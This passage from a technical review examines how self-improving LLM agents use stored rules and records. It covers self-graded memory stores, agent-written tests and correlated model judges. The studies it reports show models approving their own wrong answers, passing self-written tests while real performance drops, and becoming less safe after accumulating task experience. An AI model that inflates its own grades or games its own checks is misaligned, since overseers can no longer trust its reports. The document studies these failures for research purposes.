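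### Rules that work when they are meaningless

ReasoningBank stores rules but no records, so testing it can show whether an agent ignores its rules only because the records next to them are more useful. Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran it on four groups of WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the rules section lowered success in all four groups. But corrupting the rules, making them irrelevant or replacing them with symbols did little harm and sometimes raised success slightly. The pattern was similar with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

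To see what this implies, let $S$ be the success rate. The gain from adding rules has two parts:

$$S_{\text{rules}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{rules}} - S_{\text{filler}}) + (S_{\text{filler}} - S_{\text{none}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the rules' content, and the second is the effect of having something in that part of the prompt. If symbols work as well as rules, the first bracket is near zero and nothing the agent learned from its earlier attempts is helping it now, so it would be wrong to call the rise in score "learning from experience". The usual comparison, with a store and without one, measures only the total, so it can't separate the two effects.

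One possible reason a row of symbols helps is that the instructions around it make the agent more careful. ReasoningBank's original prompt requires the agent to say at each step whether it will use each lesson, which might encourage it to think about the task for longer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the presence of a block of text or its style could be responsible, but they did not isolate the feature that matters.

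Extra text does not help in every setting. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tests memory on 111 software tasks under three conditions. The agent gets a lesson from earlier work on the same software, a passage of everyday sentences unrelated to programming, or neither. It attempts each task four times in each condition.

| Model | No extra text (%) | Everyday sentences (%) | Lesson from earlier work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
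| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| GLM-5 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 57.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 69.8 | 69.1 | 74.3 |

Here the lesson beat the everyday sentences by 3.1 to 5.2 points, and the sentences alone did slightly worse than adding nothing. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a useful lesson seems only to have offset the harm from a longer prompt. These lessons were unusually good because the researchers wrote each one knowing the new task and kept it only if it had helped another model solve that task. When four existing memory systems had to find something useful in the same history, 11 of 12 combinations of system and model did no better than the model with no memory.

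### Too few runs to see a small effect

An effect that a test can't detect may still exist. Suppose a change to the rules alters the outcome on a share $d$ of $n$ tasks, in both directions about equally often. The standard error of the difference in success rate is then roughly

$$\sqrt{d/n}.$$

If one in ten of the 134 ALFWorld tasks changes outcome, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.1/134}$, or 2.7 points, so chance can easily produce a difference of 5 points either way. A loss of 30.6 points is well outside that range, but a loss of 0.8 points could occur whether the rules have no effect or add 4 or 5 points, which is about what they added to the records in ExpeL's original ALFWorld test.

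Adding runs narrows the margin of error only slowly. Even with 444 runs in each condition, *VibeMemBench* has margins of about 5 points either way, and none of its gains from lessons is clearly different from zero. For ReasoningBank, the Salesforce researchers found that scores on the shopping tasks could differ by 8 points between identical runs, so a small change in score after the rules are corrupted is weak evidence of whether the agent uses them.

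Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because damaging the records had a larger effect than damaging the rules in several systems and with many models. But the tests can't support the stronger conclusion that the rules have no effect.

### Three proposed causes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that rules are often too vague or badly matched to the task, that models give them too little weight, and that some tasks don't require stored experience. They offer different evidence for each claim.

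With ReasoningBank's rules, the agent failed some tasks that it solved without rules. In some of these failures, a rule distracted the agent from what the user wanted. In others, the agent trusted a rule that didn't match the current page, or drew a conclusion without checking it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, each of these three mistakes made up roughly a third of the cases. With Qwen3-32B, distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of them, depending on the website.

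One task was to list a shop's Anker chargers and their prices. With rules, the agent typed the search but didn't press Enter, so the page showed unrelated products. One rule covered missing search results, and the agent told the user there were no Anker chargers. Without rules, it pressed Enter and found models from $8.99 to $59.99.

This evidence also complicates the main result, because in cases like this the agent clearly acted on what a rule said. The percentages for Gemini are consistent with 84 such cases out of 584 tasks. Since the rules raised the average, even more tasks must have changed from failure to success. So either the rules affected many individual tasks in both directions or outcomes varied a great deal by chance, and an unchanged average success rate could hide either.

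Some of the verdicts are doubtful too. In another printed example, a user asks about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent without rules answers $365.42 and is judged successful, but a different example dates the order behind that answer to May 2023. The agent with rules chooses an order from October 2022 and is judged to have failed. Both verdicts appear to come from a model judge, which the ReasoningBank set-up uses to label outcomes.

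**Too little weight on the rules.** Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of an ExpeL prompt influences the model's output. Let $e_i$ be the numbers that represent token $i$ inside the model, $T$ the tokens in one part of the prompt, and $L$ the loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds its output. The influence of that part is the average

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert,$$

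which is large if small changes to those tokens would change $L$ a lot. In Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion weights, the rules had consistently low scores and the records had moderate ones. The agent's current attempt had the most influence, especially in the later layers of the network.

This fits the other results, but the measurement comes from the prompt just before the agent's last action. A rule about where to start looking for a pan may have already influenced the agent's earlier actions. An empty rules section also scored higher in the early layers than the rules did, so the measure partly reflects a section's position or format.

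**Tasks that don't need the store.** On questions that test knowledge, the difference between records and rules was smaller or disappeared. GPT-4o was about equally sensitive to damage to either on GPQA-Diamond and on a set of physics and engineering questions. On FEVER, a test of checking claims, damaged records did less harm than on household tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues then added two sets of questions that require combining several facts, with 100 questions from each:

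| Text in ExpeL's store | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B (%) | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B (%) | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B (%) | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Records emptied | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Records shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Records irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Rules emptied | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Rules corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Rules irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
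| Rules replaced with symbols | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

Of the 28 scores with damaged text, 13 are higher than the score with intact text, 13 are lower and 2 are the same. This is what we would expect if the stored text made no difference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues conclude that the models already knew enough, but the models got between 35% and 66% of these questions wrong, so they evidently lacked something. A more accurate explanation may be that a record of how to answer one question doesn't supply the facts for another.

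### When agents ask for the rules

A model may also ignore rules because it already follows them. Few capable models need to be told to look up a person's exact name. A follow-up by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, let agents decide when to consult the store. With ReasoningBank, Qwen3-32B did so an average of 2.17 times per ALFWorld task. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.00 on ALFWorld, WebShop and HotpotQA. It may not have needed the rules, or it may have been less inclined to use an optional tool.

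The content of the rules mattered when agents asked for them. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro request rules from ReasoningBank but returned nothing, success fell in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.2 points. Most requests came at the first step of a task, and later ones often followed a failed search for an object. Rules may therefore look useless partly because most systems put them in the prompt whether the agent needs them or not.

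Written rules can also work better than full records of past experiences. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) compared the two using the same number of experiences. Rules raised success by 5.5% on one group of tasks with about 20 experiences, and by 23.8% on a group of search tasks with 40. Part of the advantage comes from the rules being short, since forty full records make a very long prompt, which models handle less well.

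Training can make a model depend more on its notes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to save notes and use them after its earlier context was cleared. Erasing the notes lowered success by 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes from another task lowered it by 11.5. These notes were about the task in progress, which makes them more necessary than general lessons. The method also changed the model's weights.

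### Does ignoring rules make false ones harmless?

An agent that ignores its rules also ignores the false ones. If an agent never acted on the rule about searching payment descriptions for household bills, storing that rule would waste space but wouldn't produce wrong totals. When an agent makes little use of its rules, a mistake can't spread as far through the store, but the store also can't help as much.

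But none of the seven kinds of damage was a plausible false rule. Models tend to write wrong instructions that are fluent and fit the task, and these are much harder for an agent to disregard than symbols or a remark about art. The agent in the Salesforce tests that kept estimating driving times from straight-line distances was following such a rule. In ACE, accuracy fell below that of a model without a playbook when every lesson was deliberately harmful.

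Even correct rules can do harm. In the follow-up, the researchers also gave agents ReasoningBank's rules at random steps. In five of six comparisons, the agents succeeded less often than when they asked for rules and received nothing.

Success rates can also miss some kinds of harm. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that experience from only harmless tasks could make agents less safe in high-risk situations. They attribute this to the experience's focus on getting tasks done. An agent using such experience might complete as many ordinary tasks as before but be more willing to carry out one it should refuse.

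## When the model grades its own stored answers

An agent is more likely to follow a stored answer that is marked correct. Without an outcome signal, a model has to grade the answer, usually the same model that gave it. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied how such grades affect a store. Their agents save each question with an answer and a self-grade, and see the grade again whenever they retrieve the entry. All the wrong entries come from the agents' own work rather than from planted falsehoods.

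### Bias and leniency

For entry $i$, let $U_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r_i$ be the self-grade on the same scale. The *bias* of the grade is

$$b_i = r_i - U_i,$$

so a wrong answer graded right has a bias of 1, and an accurate grade has a bias of 0. *Leniency* is the chance that a wrong answer is graded right:

$$\ell = \Pr(r_i = 1 \mid U_i = 0).$$

Asadolahi and colleagues measured leniency on factual questions, using the true answers only after the model had stored its grades.

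| Model grading its own answers | Leniency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 26–35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 36–47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 49–58% |

They warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they did not determine the correct answers in the same way for all three. But each model approved a large share of its own mistakes.

The share of stored entries that are wrong also depends on how often the model answers correctly. Suppose it accepts 31% of its wrong answers (its leniency) and 90% of its right ones. If it answers nine questions in ten correctly, about 4% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If it answers one in ten correctly, about 76% of them are wrong.

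One of the Haiku stores was even worse. Haiku had graded 144 of the store's 300 answers to factual questions as right, but only 15 of those 144 were correct. This means Haiku approved at least 45% of the wrong answers in that store, so either the 31% in the table comes from a different set of answers or one of the figures is wrong.

### Retrieval and trust

An inflated grade can make a wrong entry more influential in two ways. Some programs favour entries with high grades when they choose what to retrieve. Let $Q_i$ be the stored grade, and suppose the program retrieves entry $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i/T}$, where a lower $T$ means a stronger preference for high grades. The store has $W$ wrong entries and $R$ right ones, and the right ones all have a grade of 1. If the wrong ones have a grade of $b$ instead of 0, the chance of retrieving a wrong entry rises by a factor of

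$$A_{\text{ret}} = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R\,e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}}.$$

With 20 wrong entries, 80 right ones and $T = 1$, sampling would return a wrong entry 8.4% of the time if the model's grades were accurate, and 20% of the time if it graded every entry as right, which is 2.4 times as often. With $T = 0.5$, the rate would rise from 3.3% to 20%, a factor of 6.1.

Other programs retrieve by similarity alone, so $A_{\text{ret}}$ is 1. The agent still sees the grade, though, and may rely more on an answer marked as right. If $\tau(Q)$ is the weight it gives to an entry with grade $Q$, the influence of a wrong entry rises by

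$$A_{\text{tr}} = \frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(0)}.$$

An agent that gives three times as much weight to answers marked as right will do the same for a wrong answer marked as right. If grades affect both retrieval and trust, the two factors multiply.

Asadolahi and colleagues say that inflation "compounds" in these ways, but each formula describes a single increase. For an error to spread, the wrong entry must cause a new wrong answer, and the model must grade that answer as right too.

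### How wrong entries produce more wrong entries

Their feedback model adds this step. Let $p$ be the share of trusted entries that are wrong, where "trusted" means that the model graded them as right. The agent's error rate on new questions is

$$e(p) = \min(1,\; e_0 + \kappa p).$$

Here $e_0$ is the base error, the rate when no trusted entries are wrong. The *coupling* $\kappa$ measures how much wrong entries raise the error rate. If the model accepts a share $s$ of its right answers, the share of wrong answers among its new trusted entries is

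$$q(p) = \frac{e(p)\,\ell}{e(p)\,\ell + (1-e(p))\,s}.$$

The store settles when new entries contain the same share of wrong answers as old ones, so that $q(p) = p$. As long as the error rate stays below 1, this gives a quadratic equation:

$$\kappa(\ell - s)\,p^2 + \big(e_0(\ell - s) + s - \kappa\ell\big)\,p - e_0\ell = 0.$$

As an illustration, the table uses a base error of 0.45, a leniency of 0.31, an acceptance rate of 0.9 for right answers and a coupling of 0.38. No single agent in the experiments had this combination of values. The table also assumes that each round replaces the whole trusted store.

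| Round | Wrong share of the trusted store (%) | Error rate on new questions (%) | Wrong share of new trusted entries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 53.4 | 28.3 |
| 3 | 28.3 | 55.7 | 30.3 |
| 4 | 30.3 | 56.5 | 30.9 |
| Settled | 31.2 | 56.9 | 31.2 |

Feedback raises the share of trusted entries that are wrong from 22% to about 31%, and the share of new questions the agent gets wrong from 45% to 57%. The share of wrong entries levels off because each round adds about a third as much as the one before. If the coupling were above about 0.61 and the other values stayed the same, that share would keep rising until every trusted entry was wrong.

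The model is simplified in several ways. It uses the same leniency for every question, although a language model may recognise some kinds of mistake much better than others. It assumes that every retrieved set has the same mix of right and wrong entries as the whole store, and that harm rises linearly with the share of wrong entries. It also leaves out the size of the store, so it can't describe an agent that improves because it has collected more right answers.

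### A second judge with the same blind spots

An obvious remedy is to have another model check the grades. Let $V_i$ be the second judge's grade and $\nu_i = V_i - U_i$ its error. If a program moves the stored grade a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward $V_i$, the new bias is

$$b_i' = (1-\alpha)\,b_i + \alpha\,\nu_i.$$

When both judges approve a wrong answer, $b_i$ and $\nu_i$ are both 1, so $b_i'$ is also 1 for any value of $\alpha$. The second judge helps only on entries where it doesn't repeat the first judge's mistake.

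To express this for a whole store, write the second judge's error as $\nu = \beta b + \eta$, where $\beta$ is the extent to which it repeats the bias and $\eta$ is the part uncorrelated with it. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(b') = \big(1-\alpha(1-\beta)\big)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta).$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, so the program moves each grade halfway, and $\eta$ is zero. A judge with $\beta = 0$ cuts the variance of the bias to 25% of its original value. A judge with $\beta = 0.8$ leaves 81% of it, and a judge with $\beta = 1$ leaves all of it.

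Asadolahi and colleagues call the requirement the Error-Independence Assumption. The check must follow the truth closely, and its errors must be uncorrelated with the bias of the self-grades. They say correction requires this, but their proof rules out improvement only when $\beta$ is at least 1, so a judge that shares some of the bias can still help, though less.

They also show that no formula based on the grades alone can separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same grade. If both have a grade of 1, any rescaling gives them the same new grade. Separating them requires further information about the individual entries.

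The researchers then tried several checks on the store of 300 Haiku answers, lowering grades by the same procedure each time.

| Check | Correlation of its errors with the self-grade bias | Correlation of stored grades with truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.22 |
| Haiku answering again | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku as an adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
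| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Comparison with retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| True answers | – | 0.97 |

The stronger models and the panel barely improved the store, and GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest judge, made it worse, at 0.06. When all three GPT-5.4 models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Haiku got most of these questions wrong, so agreement would look better on easier ones. Haiku's second answers show that independence isn't enough by itself. Their errors had almost no correlation with the bias, but the answers were a poor guide to the truth.

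Checking against retrieved evidence worked much better. It lowered the grades of 123 of the 144 trusted entries but kept all 15 correct ones, so 15 of the remaining 21 trusted entries were correct. Lowering 123 grades at random would have removed about 13 of the 15. The result supports using outside sources to repair a store, although the number of correct answers is small. Because the evidence came from outside the model, the result gives little reason to think a model can repair a store from its own knowledge.

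### Self-graded database queries

Asadolahi and colleagues also tested a working agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that require a query to a real database. For each question, the agent retrieves the four most similar earlier questions, along with the queries it wrote for them and the grades it gave those queries. It then writes a new query, grades it, and stores both the query and the grade.

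In a corrected version, which they call LUCID, a program changes a grade from right to wrong if the query shows one of these signs of failure:

- it crashes, takes too long or gives different results when run twice
- it returns nothing when the question expects an answer
- it searches for a name or similar value that isn't in the question, and which the agent may have copied from another entry

The program has no access to the true answer. About 90% of the entries it flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all entries. The flags need to be accurate because lowering the grade of a useful entry does harm. If that harm equals the benefit of catching a wrong entry, the correction helps only when more than half of the flagged entries are wrong.

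| Agent | First task order (%) | Second task order (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Self-graded store | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Corrected store | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 |

The self-graded store beat no store by 1.6 points, even though the agent approved 76% of its wrong queries. The store's correct entries evidently helped more than its wrong ones hurt. Correction added another 2.9 points on average, with gains of 1.9 and 3.9 in the two task orders. With only two orders, the size of the gain is uncertain. The comparison also didn't include an agent that uses the same warning signs to fix its query immediately. Such an agent might gain as much without a store.

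The researchers used this experiment to test the feedback model. The agent's error rate was 32% when none of the retrieved entries were both wrong and trusted, and 61% when all of them were. A linear fit to the data gave a coupling of 0.38. With a base error of 0.32, a leniency of 0.76 and an acceptance rate of 0.90, the feedback model predicts that 45% of trusted entries will be wrong, while the same formula without feedback predicts 28%. The observed share was 42%.

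This match is weaker evidence than it seems. The 28% figure is based on the assumption that the agent would get 32% of questions wrong without feedback, but the agent with no store got 47.6% wrong. With 47.6%, the formula without feedback gives 43%, which is closer to the observed share than the feedback model's prediction is. A base error of 32% would be right only if a store with no wrong trusted entries raised accuracy from 52.4% to 68%, and even the corrected store reached only 56.9%.

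More likely, the 32% comes partly from easier questions. If the agent got similar questions right before, it will probably get the new one right with or without the store. Asadolahi and colleagues found a similar link within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, but questions within a level can still vary widely. The gain from correcting the grades is better evidence that wrong entries do harm, because the researchers changed the grades and kept the questions the same.

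### Tests that the agent writes for itself

Running a program gives a model evidence that it doesn't get from reading its own answer, but someone has to decide what to test. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let the agents decide. Each agent wrote a program to play an Atari video game, and in each of ten rounds it could rewrite both the program and the tests. The researchers measured the program's real score separately, under conditions the agent never saw, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous move.

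Seven models each produced a final program for each of five games. All 35 programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, yet 15 of them did worse than choosing moves at random. GPT-5.5's programs all got perfect scores on its own tests, but its Pong program lost 21–0 and its Seaquest program scored zero points.

Some agents never found a good program, and others found one and then made it worse. In one run of Breakout, a game of hitting a ball at a wall of bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout.

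Part of the gap comes from the hidden conditions, which an agent could not have known to test. They make the experiment hard, but users of real software also do things its developers didn't expect.

Guo and colleagues tried two rules to make the agents' tests stricter. One forbade changes that weakened the tests, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial one. Each rule lowered the final Breakout score for four of six models. An agent can follow both rules and still test the wrong things.

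Their own remedy, SEAL, compares each new program with the current one in a hidden test. The agent learns only whether the system accepted the new version. If the new version is clearly worse, the system keeps the old program and its tests. In a smaller Breakout comparison, four models each proposed the same number of changes under three conditions:

| What decides whether to keep a change | Average final score | Average fall from the best score |
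|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| The agent's own tests | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| SEAL's hidden test | 15.4 | 0.4 |

Here, the agents' own tests produced about four-fifths of the improvement, which means that much of the benefit came from being able to reject a change and keep the old program. Self-written tests did worse in the larger comparison, which did not equalise the number of proposals. Using them to decide whether to accept a change lowered the score for three of the five models with results, while using the hidden test raised it for all six models.

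Even a hidden test can accept a worse program. In one run, it accepted a program whose test score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 but whose real score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8.

Guo and colleagues also give a general limit. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of everything the agent can see when a change is sound, and $P_-$ the distribution when the change makes the program worse. Any rule based only on this evidence rejects sound changes at some rate $\alpha$ and accepts harmful ones at some rate $\beta$, with

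$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-).$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%. Tests the model writes itself help only if their results differ between good and bad changes.

The results of an agent's own checks often differ from those of the official tests. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, which studied ten agents that work by typing computer commands. The researchers ran the official tests on each agent's first complete solution and used models to read the records and decide what the agent's own checks had concluded.

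The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time, often with tests they had written. They caught 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of right ones. When they reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but only 52% of the solutions they passed were right. Failed checks were therefore much stronger evidence than passed ones, and a store that kept every passed solution would be almost half wrong. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one, so the checks were probably useful while the agents were still working.

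### Several agents vet each lesson

A system can require several agents to approve a lesson before storing it, instead of having one agent check its own work. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call their method for this Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV) in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, which first appeared in June 2026 as *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap*. An agent falls into the trap when it treats its own mistake as correct and stores a lesson based on it. In one example, an airline's rules forbid using a travel certificate to pay for a booking change. The agent tries it, the payment fails, and the agent stores the advice to reorder the steps and try again.

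EDV has three stages:

1. Two agents, built on different models, attempt the task twice each without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four attempts and writes one to three lessons.
3. The two agents review each lesson separately, using all four attempts, the task's rules and any replies from the tools. The system stores the lesson only if both approve.

The models were MiniMax-M2.1, Mimo-V2-Flash and GLM-4.7, and none saw true answers or official scores. Three people then read lessons from shop tasks on which at least one attempt had failed, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. They found the trap in 22% of lessons when one agent reflected on its own attempt, 16% with ReasoningBank, 11% with a ReasoningBank variant that compares four attempts by the same model, and 5% with EDV.

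The main test was τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under written company rules. These are the results on held-out tasks, averaged over three runs, with MiniMax-M2.1 as the agent each time:

| Store | Average (%) | Telecom (%) | Shop (%) | Airline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 85.5 | 82.2 | 61.5 |
| One agent's reflections | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.3 | 61.7 |
| ReasoningBank | 77.9 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 64.0 |
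| ReasoningBank, four attempts | 81.1 | 91.4 | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| EDV | 85.1 | 97.2 | 87.0 | 71.0 |

A single agent's reflections added almost nothing, while EDV added 8.7 points. Only some of this gain seems to come from vetting. On shop tasks that the agents had already seen while building the store, EDV scored 88.6%, compared with 87.1% without the review stage and between 86.6% and 87.1% with one model in all the roles. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences. The lessons may also have given MiniMax outside information that the other two models had and it lacked.

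The researchers tested more directly whether false lessons do harm. They chose held-out shop tasks where the agent would normally retrieve a lesson containing the trap, then removed or corrected that lesson and left the others in place.

| False lesson | Repeated the mistake (%) | Completed the task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50 | 40 |
| Removed | 30 | 55 |
| Corrected | 20 | 65 |

Each row covers 60 attempts, some of which may repeat the same task. These cases show an agent acting on a plausible false rule, which the tests with symbols and remarks about art could not show. They don't show how often such lessons matter overall.

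### Does agreement count as independent evidence?

EDV depends on its two reviewers making different mistakes. Zhu and colleagues report enough to check this, because people also marked the proposed lessons as right or wrong. One reviewer approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other approved 32%. If their errors were independent, both would approve $0.40 \times 0.32$, or 12.8%, of the wrong lessons. The actual figure was 12%, so the reviewers' errors seem to have been nearly independent of each other on this set. Requiring both to approve a lesson raised the share of right lessons from 80% to 96.5%, but also rejected 18% of the right ones. The paper doesn't give the number of lessons, so the 12% could be quite imprecise.

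Models in other studies share many more errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the joint rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The average correlation between 15 open models judging fixed claims was about 0.25. If EDV's reviewers had that correlation, both would approve about 18.5% of the wrong lessons instead of 12%.

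Choosing models from different developers helped little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depended as much on how often each judge was wrong as on how similar the judges were.

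Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is useful but far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give. Some of these shared errors may be matters of interpretation, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

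*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree with each other more when they are wrong. Agreement between samples from one model can also mislead. Bahuguna found it a poor guide with small models, and it can fail with larger ones too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often but was slightly more accurate.

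EDV's reviewers may have done better because they could compare a lesson with the company's written rules, the tools' replies and attempts by a different model. Asadolahi and colleagues' panel had none of this evidence when it judged factual answers, so it had to rely on its own beliefs. The difference suggests that independence depends more on the evidence judges can consult than on the number of judges.

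The evidence can also become less independent over time. EDV's review prompt puts retrieved lessons in the same field as the company's rules. If both reviewers approve a false lesson, it may later appear in that field as though it were a rule, and the reviewers could then use it to judge new lessons.

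## A store that is never cleaned: when false entries take over

A false entry may need only to come from a similar task to influence an agent, even if it doesn't look like a rule. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when an agent retrieves a record of a very similar task, its new output usually resembles the old one. They call this *experience-following*. It helps if the old output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and a program may then store it again.

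### Repeating earlier outputs, errors included

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, all using GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans the next three seconds of a car's path, and one identifies attacks on internet-connected devices. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records and retrieved between one and four for each new task. The researchers compared four rules for adding new records:

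| Which attempts the program stores | Hospital records (%) | Driving (%) | Network attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that match the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for two agents and made almost no difference for the third. Storing only the entries a model approved, a kind of self-grading, nearly doubled the score on hospital records but lowered it on driving. Using the true answers to decide what to store was the only method that helped all three agents.

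Similar outputs are weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. Xiong and colleagues ran a more direct test on the driving agent by giving it the same retrieved records with the true paths in place of its own. Its success rate rose at once, so the stored errors had been lowering it. When the agent stored everything, or whatever a model approved, the gap between the two versions widened as the run went on, which means the errors did more harm over time.

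Deleting bad records can help, but it also needs a good judge. One rule removed records that had led to poor results over at least five retrievals. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when true answers determined which results were poor, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a model decided. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (July 2026 version) suggests that the results of later tasks can serve as "free quality labels" for stored records, but these labels are free only if something outside the model already reports how those tasks went.

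### One question, asked 150 times

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler store to test where this process leads if nobody ever deletes anything. In each run, a model repeatedly answers the same question, such as what an invented company's quarterly revenue was. The store starts with ten entries. In the main test, one gives the true figure and nine give a false figure that differs from it by one digit.

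At each step, a program draws eight entries at random and shows them to the model. The model answers, and the program adds the answer to the store. The prompt doesn't warn that entries may be wrong, and the entries carry no grades. After 150 steps the store has 160 entries. The original true entry is still among them, so at most 159 of the 160, or 99.4%, can be false.

The *false share* $f$ is the fraction of entries that are false. The *copy function* $\gamma(j)$ is the chance that the model gives a false answer when $j$ of the $k$ entries it sees are false. Chen and colleagues measured $\gamma$ by counting answers during the runs.

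### When the false share rises and when it falls

Suppose the store has $n$ entries, so $fn$ of them are false, and the model's next answer is false with probability $g$. After that answer, the store has $n+1$ entries, and on average $fn+g$ of them are false. The expected change in the false share is

$$\frac{fn+g}{n+1} - f = \frac{g-f}{n+1}.$$

The share of false entries in the store therefore tends to move toward the share of new answers that are false.

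The value of $g$ depends on which entries the program draws and how the model responds to them:

$$g = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \Pr(j \text{ false entries drawn})\,\gamma(j).$$

When false entries are rare, a draw seldom contains more than one, and the chance that it contains one is about $kf$. If the model makes no mistakes when every entry it sees is true, then $g \approx kf\,\gamma(1)$. This is larger than $f$ only if

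$$\gamma(1) > \frac{1}{k}.$$

With eight entries per draw, false entries spread through a mostly true store if the model copies a lone false entry more than one time in eight (12.5%), and disappear if it copies one less often.

In a store of 100 entries, two of them false, about 15% of draws contain exactly one false entry and fewer than 1% contain both. If a model copies a lone false entry 5% of the time, roughly 1% of its answers are false. That is below the 2% already in the store, so the false share shrinks. At a copying rate of 20%, at least 3% of answers are false and the share grows.

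### Two outcomes and a misleading average

Chen and colleagues ran the main test on five open models, with 44 invented topics for each. In the table, a run ends in *capture* if more than half of the entries in its final store are false.

| Model | False answers with 4 of 8 entries false (%) | With 6 of 8 (%) | With 7 of 8 (%) | With 8 of 8 (%) | Runs ending in capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 10 | 93 | 100 | 30 of 44 |
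| Granite 4.1 8B | 27 | 59 | 86 | 100 | 31 of 44 |
| Phi-4 | 21 | 52 | 91 | 100 | 32 of 44 |
| Ministral 8B | 21 | 71 | 86 | 100 | 36 of 44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54 | 88 | 90 | 100 | 44 of 44 |

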